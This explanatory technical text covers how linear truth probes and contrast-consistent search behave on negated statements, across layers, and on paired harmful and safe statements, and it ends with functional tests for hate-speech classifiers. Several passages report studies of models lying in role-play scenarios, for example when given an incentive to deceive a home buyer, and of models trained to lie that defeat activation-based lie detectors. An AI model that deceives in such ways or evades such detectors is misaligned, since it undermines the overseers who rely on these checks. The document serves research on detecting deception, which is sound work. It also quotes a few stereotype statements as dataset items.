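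The number statements provide stronger evidence because neither half of the pair contains a negation. Probes trained on both halves still did better on datasets that look nothing like number comparisons. In the two larger models, they classified more than 95% of the affirmative translations correctly with every fitting method. Mean-difference probes trained on the city pair were an exception. They did poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

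Their explanation for the gains is that affirmative statements give a probe two features to use, truth and possibly how closely the things in the statement are associated, as Beijing is with China. Association correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use either feature or both, and any part of its score that comes from association will favor the wrong label on negated statements. When the training set includes both kinds of statement, association no longer predicts the label.

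Negation also reverses the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave its text. For the city statements, the correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For the translations, it was 0.95 and −0.89. The correlation becomes negative because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on the affirmative translations but worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated. Negated statements therefore also test whether a truth probe is detecting plausibility instead of truth.

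### Deriving when the probe works, fails or reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this idea into a formula. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation vector of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation in the dataset. Affirmative and negated statements are in separate datasets, so $\mu_i$ includes the effects of the topic and of the word "not". $t_G$ is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

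| Statement | $\tau$ (truth) | $p$ (polarity) | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 for both statements that mention France and −1 for both that mention Japan. So $t_P$ is the association feature in another notation, since it separates statements whose terms belong together from those whose terms don't, and "not" has no effect on it. It differs from a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 for truth within either polarity.

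If we fit a mean-difference probe only to affirmative statements, for which $p = 1$, true statements average $\mu_i + t_G + t_P$ and false ones average $\mu_i - t_G - t_P$. Their difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so the probe's direction is $t_G + t_P$.

For negated statements, $p = -1$. True ones average $\mu_i + t_G - t_P$, false ones average $\mu_i - t_G + t_P$, and the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. The gap between the mean scores of true and false negated statements is the dot product of this difference with the probe's direction:

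$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

The cross terms cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the angle between the two vectors. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones on average. If the lengths are equal, it performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, it ranks the false ones higher on average.

In a numerical example, $t_G$ is (2, 0), $t_P$ is (0, 1), and each dataset's average has been subtracted. A true affirmative statement is then at (2, 1) and a false one at (−2, −1). The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (2, 1)/√5, which gives them scores of 2.24 and −2.24. A true negated statement is at (2, −1) and scores (4 − 1)/√5 = 1.34, while a false one scores −1.34. The probe still separates true negated statements from false ones, but with a smaller gap than for affirmative statements.

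If the lengths are 1 and 2 instead, the direction is (1, 2)/√5. A true negated statement is then at (1, −2) and scores (1 − 4)/√5 = −1.34, while a false one scores 1.34. If both lengths are 1.58, which is between these two cases, a true negated statement is at (1.58, −1.58). This point is at right angles to the probe's direction, so true and false negated statements both score 0.

The data behind the table include normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The last column shows results for a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

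| Length of $t_G$ | Length of $t_P$ | Gap, affirmative | Gap, negated | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated | AUROC on either polarity after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.47 | 2.68 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 4.47 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.47 | −2.68 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

All three affirmative-trained probes have the same AUROC on affirmative statements, so no amount of affirmative test data could distinguish them. Training on both polarities helps because the differences $2(t_G + t_P)$ and $2(t_G - t_P)$ average to $2t_G$, which contains only general truth. When $t_G is short, however, this training makes the probe worse on affirmative statements, because it no longer uses $t_P$, which helped classify them. In the last row, AUROC on these statements falls from 0.999 to 0.92.

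A few negated examples are not enough. If a share $s$ of the training statements is negated, the mean difference points along

$$(1-s)(t_G + t_P) + s(t_G - t_P) = t_G + (1 - 2s)\,t_P$$

In the last row of the table, $s$ must exceed 37.5% before the probe stops reversing. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to more than 16,000 affirmative ones, a share of about 3%. Their probes were not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it makes the small improvement unsurprising.

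A model may not have a general truth direction $t_G$. Truth is the product of association and polarity, and a weighted sum of two features can't reproduce their product, for the same reason that summed word vectors can't handle "guilty" and "not innocent". A linear truth probe can therefore work for both affirmative and negated statements only where the model has already combined association and polarity.

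### Building a detector from the two directions

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from six datasets of affirmative statements and their negations, mainly using the final token's vector at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Across affirmative and negated statements combined, $t_G$ separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. When they left one topic out of the training data and tested on it, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula requires. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

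Affirmative and negated statements can need different thresholds even when they have the same position along $t_G$ relative to their own dataset, because $\mu_i$ depends on polarity. In the first row of the table, true statements average 2 along $t_G$ and false ones average −2. If "not" adds 2 to every score, true negated statements average 4 and false ones average 0. This doesn't change how negated statements rank against each other, but a threshold of 0 classifies half of the false ones as true.

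Their method, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), corrects for this in four steps:

1. Estimate $t_G$ by least squares from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Fit a logistic regression that separates affirmative from negated statements, and keep its direction.
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its scores along these two directions.
4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from the two numbers.

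The table compares its accuracy with that of three other methods trained on the same statements. One of these, contrast-consistent search, needs no truth labels. The "±" values are standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Method | New topics | Role-play answers |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |
| Mean difference | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
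| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% ± 6.4 | 73% ± 12 |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression does as well as TTPD, so most of the benefit comes from training on both polarities. The mean difference does nearly as well. In a balanced training set, it is the same direction as $t_G$, and TTPD adds a correction for polarity.

The role-play column is harder to interpret. Bürger and colleagues gave 26 scenarios to Llama 3 8B, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. For example, the model plays an estate agent selling a house that either has termites or doesn't. They generated 208 answers, which the first author sorted by hand. They kept the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths and left out the rest. If most of the lies came from the versions with an incentive, which seems likely, a probe could score well by responding to the scenario instead of the answer.

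A later test makes that possibility less likely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight published probes they evaluated failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt. Bürger co-authored this paper too.

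### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and argue that the failure comes more from the language model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic at a time and tested them on the negations of those statements, using six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

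| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama 2 13B Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, which supports the view that the model matters more than the fitting method. When Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the separation themselves.

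The 0.5 threshold is very low, however, because a probe with no information about truth would exceed it on about half the topics. A result of 4 of 6 is therefore weak evidence. The results of 0 of 6 and 6 of 6 are more informative, since each would happen by chance only once in 64 times if the topics were independent. Even 6 of 6 shows only that $t_G$ was longer than $t_P$, and a detector needs an AUROC far above 0.5.

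The derivation partly supports both sides. The relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ depend on the model's activations, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can succeed on negated ones in one model and reverse in another, even with the same method. But a builder who trains on both affirmative and negated statements can recover $t_G$ even where $t_P$ is longer, and choosing the training statements is the builder's job. The failure is entirely due to the model only if $t_G$ is absent or too small to detect. That may be the case for Llama 2 7B at the layer used, where true and false statements separated noticeably on only one topic, the Spanish translations.

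Evidence from a different task suggests that some recent models combine a sentence's polarity with its content. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption ("John did not visit PlaceA") and a claim ("John visited PlaceA") and asked whether the claim was true, false or undecidable. Qwen3-8B was almost always right in all four combinations of affirmative and negated sentences. They replaced a 64-dimensional part of its activations with the same part from another input. When this part was meant to carry the claim's polarity, the answer changed as predicted in at least 88% of cases in every control condition. This makes it less plausible that probes fail because capable models ignore "not". It doesn't establish a single direction for truth, because the replaced part had 64 dimensions and the facts were in the prompt.

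### The answer depends on the layer

Bao and colleagues examined one layer per model, as did Bürger and colleagues. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every true statement below almost every false one. By the middle layers, the probes separated true from false well on both affirmative and negated statements.

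To find out why, they measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explained.

| Layer | General truth, $t_G$ | Polarity-sensitive truth, $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger | smaller and falling |

If the directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. Layer 7 then has a ratio of nearly 1 to 4, as in the reversing case of the worked example. At layer 12 the lengths are equal, so the formula predicts chance accuracy. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' finding that, at layer 12 of a closely related model, the affirmative direction did not separate true negated statements from false ones. It may also explain the mixed result that Bao and colleagues obtained for the 8-billion-parameter models at about the same depth, since small differences between topics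 could push accuracy above or below chance.

Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Earlier plots by Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a progression. In Llama 2 13B, one axis separated true from false affirmative statements about cities, and another did the same for negated statements. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles in later ones, and eventually lined up. In the formula, $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ at the first stage, equal in length at the second, and shorter at the third. A claim that a model lacks a consistent truth direction therefore needs results from all its layers, which the 2025 comparison of models doesn't have.

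### Where transfer still fails

A probe can pass the negation test in a middle layer without being a general truth detector. At layer 25, the probes trained on city statements also worked on two statements joined by "and", but did much worse when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. One trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so true and false five-city statements were separable, but along a different direction. The drop began with lists of three cities, which can't be judged by the shortcut that works for two, checking whether both are in the country.

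Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", lost much of their accuracy on equations with two operations and more on equations with three. Even probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer, so length may account for some of the loss.

The prompt also affects the results. The researchers compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple city statements, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost at right angles in some layers, and probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at particular layers. In the Llama models, adding the question made probes trained on arithmetic transfer better to city statements.

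A probe's output can also depend on earlier statements in the prompt. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examined probes on statements that follow an affirmed or negated premise. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, a premise can change how the probe classifies the statement after it. This may be reasonable if the premise bears on the statement, but tests that use only isolated sentences won't detect it.

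A truth probe that handles negation correctly can still miss lies from a model trained to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt made the models lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, consistent with the trend across the Llama models. But the two detectors that were activation probes did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to lie and whose actual beliefs Cooney had verified from their written reasoning.

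### What a tester should measure and report

The test first requires a set of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements. Two hundred of each is a reasonable start. The topics should be absent from the training data. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements about cities remained separable even after they removed both truth directions, so something specific to the topic still indicated the label. The negations should include forms other than "not", such as "fails to" and "is outside".

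Evaluations should report AUROC separately for affirmative and negated statements. The reversing probe in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements and 0.03 on negated ones. On an equal mix, its overall AUROC is about 0.63 if "not" causes no overall shift in the scores, so the probe looks weak rather than reversed. If only a tenth of the test statements are negated, the overall AUROC is 0.94, and most readers would consider the probe good. Flipping the probe's sign would not help, because it would then fail on affirmative statements.

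True-positive and false-positive rates at the intended threshold should also be reported separately for affirmative and negated statements. If AUROC is high for both polarities but these rates differ widely, the probe's direction separates true from false statements within each polarity, but a single threshold doesn't suit both. A polarity correction like the one in TTPD is then worth trying.

To compare layers, the tester computes two mean differences at each layer, $d_A$ between true and false affirmative statements and $d_N$ between true and false negated ones. In the formula these are $2(t_G + t_P)$ and $2(t_G - t_P)$, so

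$$t_G = \frac{d_A + d_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{d_A - d_N}{4}, \qquad d_A \cdot d_N = 4\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

A mean difference trained on affirmative statements will reverse on negated ones at layers where the dot product is negative, and will perform at chance where it is near zero. The estimates are noisy, so each layer should be judged by its AUROC on held-out statements. The best layer is the one with the highest AUROC on its worse polarity, because the affirmative AUROC alone may be close to 1 at almost every layer. The final test of the chosen layer needs new statements, since the highest of 32 noisy results will be somewhat too good. It should also use the prompt format in which the detector will run.

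## Testing a probe trained without labels on harmful statements and their reversals

A truth probe trained on labelled statements learns what the labellers think is true, so if they label a common misconception as true, the probe learns to give it a high score. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Because CCS works entirely with opposites, it seems a natural way to test whether a model represents a harmful statement and its reversal differently. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tried this on 16 language models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (AAAI proceedings).

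### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Take a set of yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). One version of each question is true, but the method doesn't use the information about which one.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.
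4. Fit a linear probe that turns each vector into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of two losses over all questions.
5. Score each question by $\tilde p = \frac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\right]$ and compare the result with 0.5.

The two losses are

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

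The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two numbers toward 0.

Step 3 is necessary because the two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Without it, a probe could give almost 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and almost 0 to every text ending in "No". Both losses would then be close to zero even though the probe had learned nothing about cats. After the subtraction, each set of vectors averages zero, so no linear score can be high for one whole set and low for the other.

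CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7% on the same activations, so CCS found much of the information without labels, but not all of it.

### Why the sign stays undetermined

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true version and 0.1 to every false one. The consistency loss is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.01. A probe with the opposite weights gives 0.1 to every true version and 0.9 to every false one, and it has the same losses. So training can split the statements into two groups but can't determine which group is true.

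Burns and colleagues handled this in their evaluation by computing accuracy under both assignments and keeping the higher figure. This accuracy can't fall below 50%, and a probe that ranked every false statement above every true one would score 100%. The measure would therefore hide the kind of reversal Levinstein and Herrmann found when they tested truth probes trained with labels on negations.

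They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is then the false one. This only works if the probe classifies joined statements correctly. Researchers tend to use labels instead. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, trains CCS without labels and then uses its training labels to decide whether to flip the score.

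### The objection from salient features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS losses don't favour truth over other properties. Let $h$ be any property of a question, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose the probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version. Then

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

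so this probe has the lowest possible loss, whatever $h$ stands for. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would find it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The two versions of each prompt ended in "positive" and "negative", and CCS normally classified the reviews well. They then added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. CCS now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. One likely reason is that the last word matches Alice's opinion in only one of the two versions, just as it matches the actual sentiment in only one. Logistic regression trained with labels still worked, so information about the review's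 sentiment had not disappeared.

The prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which is a strong hint, but a similar problem occurs with more natural text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used news-site comments that differed in several properties at once, including toxicity and sexual explicitness. Although the prompt named the property to judge, most methods did well when the target was toxicity and badly when it was the less prominent property. This matters for harm detectors because a method can pick up a different kind of harm from the intended one, just as it can pick up an unrelated feature.

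The confidence loss seems to be partly responsible. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn for probes on Llama 2 7B. For statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both losses, 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss, which enforces the logical constraint that motivated CCS, therefore contributed little in these tests. They also found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, so CCS works well when the property of interest causes much of that variation.

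Better normalisation may help. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the activations and normalises each group separately, to reduce the influence of prominent but irrelevant features. The builder still has to check whether the feature the probe then finds is the intended one.

### Pairs of harmful and safe statements

Polarity-Aware CCS, a method from Sadiekh and colleagues, trains an ordinary CCS probe with the usual losses, then checks whether its outputs for a harmful statement are the reverse of its outputs for the paired safe statement. The losses only link the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same statement, so training doesn't require the probe to give the two statements in a pair different outputs.

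They built three datasets:

- The "mixed" set has 622 pairs. In some, the safe statement is the negation of the harmful one. In others it is an independent statement on the same topic, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".
- The "not" set has 625 pairs built around negation. Either statement can contain the "not": "Men should not show vulnerability" is harmful, while "Blacks are not degenerates" would be the safe half of its pair.
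- The control set repeats the "not" set with the meaningless marker "ttt" in place of "not".

In the "not" set, 52.8% of harmful statements and 47.5% of safe ones contain "not". This balance is a strength of the design, because a rule that called every statement with "not" harmful would be right only about 53% of the time. But the pairs are less closely matched than the description suggests. For example, the extended version of the paper by Sadiekh and colleagues pairs "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles", which differs in wording as well as polarity.

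The 16 models range from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The nine small ones are versions of DeBERTa, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The seven large ones are three versions of Llama 8B, including the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, and four versions of Gemma 2. Sadiekh and colleagues trained probes at every layer, a total of 204 across the small models and 239 across the large ones, with ten training runs each.

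### The three metrics

Each pair gives four probe outputs. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the outputs for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and let $h_+$ and $h_-$ be the corresponding outputs for the harmful statement.

The first metric, empirical separation accuracy, measures how often safe statements score above 0.5 and harmful ones below it. Each statement gets the usual CCS score, which is $\frac{1}{2}(s_+ + 1 - s_-)$ for the safe one and $\frac{1}{2}(h_+ + 1 - h_-)$ for the harmful one.

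Polar-Consistency (PC) measures whether agreeing with the safe statement gets the same output as rejecting the harmful one, and vice versa:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_+ - h_-)^2 + (s_- - h_+)^2\right] \cdot \operatorname{sign}(s_+ - h_+) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(h_- - s_-)$$

The squared part is zero when the outputs mirror each other perfectly. The two signs agree if the probe favours the same statement under both endings, and PC is negative if the signs disagree.

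The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = s_+ h_+ + s_- h_-$$

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the metrics with four simulated cases. These are not measurements from any model.

| Case | $s_+$ | $s_-$ | $h_+$ | $h_-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated, safe statement favoured | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
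| Separated, harmful statement favoured | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Inverted, both statements accepted | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Unseparated | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Here, "inverted" means that the probe accepts both the safe statement and its opposite, which is a contradiction. This differs from the reversal of a truth probe. A probe that consistently scores the harmful statement higher belongs in the second row.

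The unseparated case has the lowest CI of the four because most of its outputs are small, and so are their products. A low CI therefore doesn't establish separation. Sadiekh and colleagues recommend reading all three metrics together, which is sound advice because each is easy to misread alone.

### A pair worked through the metrics

For example, the harmful statement "Left-handed people should be barred from teaching" and the safe statement "Left-handed people should not be barred from teaching" might give the outputs $s_+ = 0.80$, $s_- = 0.25$, $h_+ = 0.25$ and $h_- = 0.70$.

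The safe statement scores $\frac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.75) = 0.775$ and the harmful one $\frac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.30) = 0.275$, so the probe classifies both correctly. For PC, the squared differences are $(0.80 - 0.70)^2 = 0.01$ and $(0.25 - 0.25)^2 = 0$. Their average is 0.005 and both signs are positive, so PC is 0.005. CI is $0.80 \cdot 0.25 + 0.25 \cdot 0.70 = 0.375$.

The next table adds four variations. In the third and fourth rows, "ttt" replaces "not". The probe responds to the rest of the sentence, so it now gives the safe statement nearly the same outputs as the harmful one.

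| Probe outputs | $s_+$ | $s_-$ | $h_+$ | $h_-$ | Safe score | Harmful score | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.275 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Weights reversed | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| "ttt" for "not" | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.295 | 0.275 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| "ttt" for "not", one output slightly lower | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.20 | 0.53 |
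| No information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Reversing the probe's weights swaps its classification of the two statements but leaves PC unchanged, and CI too if the four outputs add up to 2. Since CCS doesn't determine the probe's sign, a layer that seems to favour harmful statements may be an ordinary layer with a reversed probe. Sadiekh and colleagues give an accuracy of at least 0.75 for both of their first two simulated cases, which differ in almost exactly this way. The second case can reach that accuracy only if the labels are swapped.

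A probe with no information gets a perfect PC, although CI helps to catch that case. When the two statements get nearly equal outputs, a tiny change in one output can move PC from clearly positive to clearly negative, as it does here when $s_+$ goes from 0.27 to 0.23. The average PC over many such pairs could be close to zero because positive and negative values cancel.

### What the probes found in each layer

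Large models separated harmful from safe statements much more often than small ones. Across the mixed and "not" sets, accuracy exceeded 0.625 in 52.4% of the large models' layers and reached 0.75 in 28%. In the small models, the shares were 19% and 1.6%. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B was among the best, with accuracy above 0.8 and CI below 0.4.

Even the good layers were far from the ideal case. In large models, the median values associated with an accuracy of at least 0.75 were 0.055 for PC and 0.410 for CI. If the outputs mirrored each other exactly, with $s_+ = h_- = q$ and $s_- = h_+ = 1 - q$, CI would be $2q(1-q)$, so a value of 0.41 would correspond to typical outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29, compared with 0.92 and 0.11 in the simulated example. The probe ranks these pairs correctly more often than not, but the margin is modest.

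In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, a talk about the work, Agarwal says the tested models contain inverted, unseparated and well-separated layers. He shows a star-shaped plot of PC against CI in which each kind of layer occupies a different region, and says each dot is a layer of a model. The paper contains what appears to be the same plot, but according to its caption, the dots are all possible combinations of theoretical scores. If the caption is right, the star shape comes from the formulas and is not evidence about the models.

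Instruction-tuned and safety-tuned models had higher accuracy, lower CI and less variation between layers than the untuned ones. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning makes a model's internal beliefs more coherent. The results could also arise because tuned models are better at representing whether "Yes" is a suitable reply, which would improve scores on any topic.

### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

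The control replaces "not" with "ttt" to test whether the separation depends on negation. In the large models, this worsened PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. The mixed set differed from the "not" set by only 0.030 in PC and 0.073 in CI. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the metrics respond to real polarity and are robust to rephrasing.

If a probe tracks a sentence's meaning, its accuracy should drop when "not" is removed. Without "not", the safe statement about left-handed teachers expresses the harmful view, so both statements in the pair are harmful. If the "not" was in the harmful statement, both become safe. The labels don't change, so a probe that classifies the new meanings correctly matches only one of the two labels. Accuracy then falls towards 50%, and CI rises because both statements get the same answer.

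The drop shows that the probe did not rely entirely on topic or on other words in the sentence. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects negation, since a nonsense word may disturb the model's processing in other ways. The extended version reports tests with other markers, including "moo", "432" and a string of slashes. Accuracy fell with every marker in models that had separated the statements to begin with. In the Gemma models, the slashes disturbed PC and CI the most, so part of the change depends on the marker.

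A better control would use an ordinary word that keeps the sentence grammatical, such as "Left-handed people should always be barred from teaching". The tester would also update the labels and check that the score moves to the harmful side. This tests a specific prediction, whereas a drop in accuracy could come from almost any damage to the sentence.

If the scores don't drop, the reason depends on the accuracy before the replacement. Most layers in the small models were already near 50%, which is chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If accuracy was high and stays high, the probe is using something other than the negation, perhaps differences in wording between loosely matched pairs. This may matter for the DeBERTa model tuned on hate speech, whose pattern of separation looked much the same in all three datasets. Sadiekh and colleagues suggest that its representations are more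 robust, but a harm probe's accuracy should fall when a statement loses the one word that decides whether it is harmful.

### What the method can establish about harm

High separation accuracy on the "not" set shows that many harmful statements and their reversals differ along a direction in the layer's activations, and that a label-free method can find that direction. CCS tends to find prominent features, so its success suggests that this difference is prominent. If logistic regression separates the same pairs and CCS doesn't, the layer contains the information but another feature is more prominent.

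Neither result shows that the direction represents harm. The statements are mostly stereotypes and opinions about social groups, and the safe versions also tend to be truer, kinder and more socially acceptable, so a probe for any of these properties could separate the pairs. Truth is an especially likely alternative, since the CCS training texts include a question about whether "Yes" or "No" fits each statement. To tell truth from harm, a tester would need labelled examples of harmful truths and harmless falsehoods, such as accurate instructions for making a poison and the claim that Paris is in Japan. The pairs are also weak evidence about harmful requests, which usually don't assert anything that could be true or false.

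Prominence is also a problem if the builder has a particular definition of harm in mind, such as one platform's rules. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a related label-free method, which uses a model's answers instead of its activations, on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing because nothing in the task indicated that preference. A content policy is less arbitrary, but its finer distinctions may be no easier to find without labeled examples.

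A builder also needs labels to choose the sign, measure accuracy, pick the best layer and set a threshold. Canavan and colleagues add that CCS assumes roughly equal numbers of each class in the training data. Harmful examples are rare in ordinary traffic, so the builder has to know which examples are harmful to assemble a balanced set.

Training a harm detector without labels saves little work, because whoever writes a harmful statement and its safe reversal already knows which is which. It saves more on the questions CCS was designed for, which people can't answer reliably. With harmful statements and their reversals, a builder can train a labelled probe on the same activations and use CCS only to check how prominent the distinction is.

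## Testing text classifiers on negation, counter-speech and harmless uses of harmful words

Hate-speech filters and content-moderation services also have to tell harmful text from its opposites. Most are neural networks trained on labelled comments, so they can learn new internal features for the task. A linear probe can only use features that a model already computes. Even so, many filters and moderation services flag text that condemns hate, because it shares words with hateful text.

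### Functional tests

Developers usually evaluate a classifier by its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. This can hide a complete failure on an uncommon kind of text. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, and 20 of them quote hate to condemn it. A classifier that gets all 20 wrong and 95% of the rest right is still 93.1% accurate.

A functional test is a small set of cases that isolates one ability. All its cases have the same correct label, and the tester reports its score separately from those of other tests. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the examples "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. A classifier that responds only to the word "hate" flags both sentences, so it passes the first test but fails the second.

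*HateCheck* (2020), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, has 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Some tests contain hate expressed in different ways, such as through slurs or profanity. Others contain harmless text that resembles hate, including negated hateful statements and denunciations that quote hate or refer to it directly ("You have to stop calling [group] disgusting"). Scores on the two kinds of test have to be read together. For example, the commercial filter SiftNinja scored well on the harmless tests mainly because it labelled nearly everything non-hateful.

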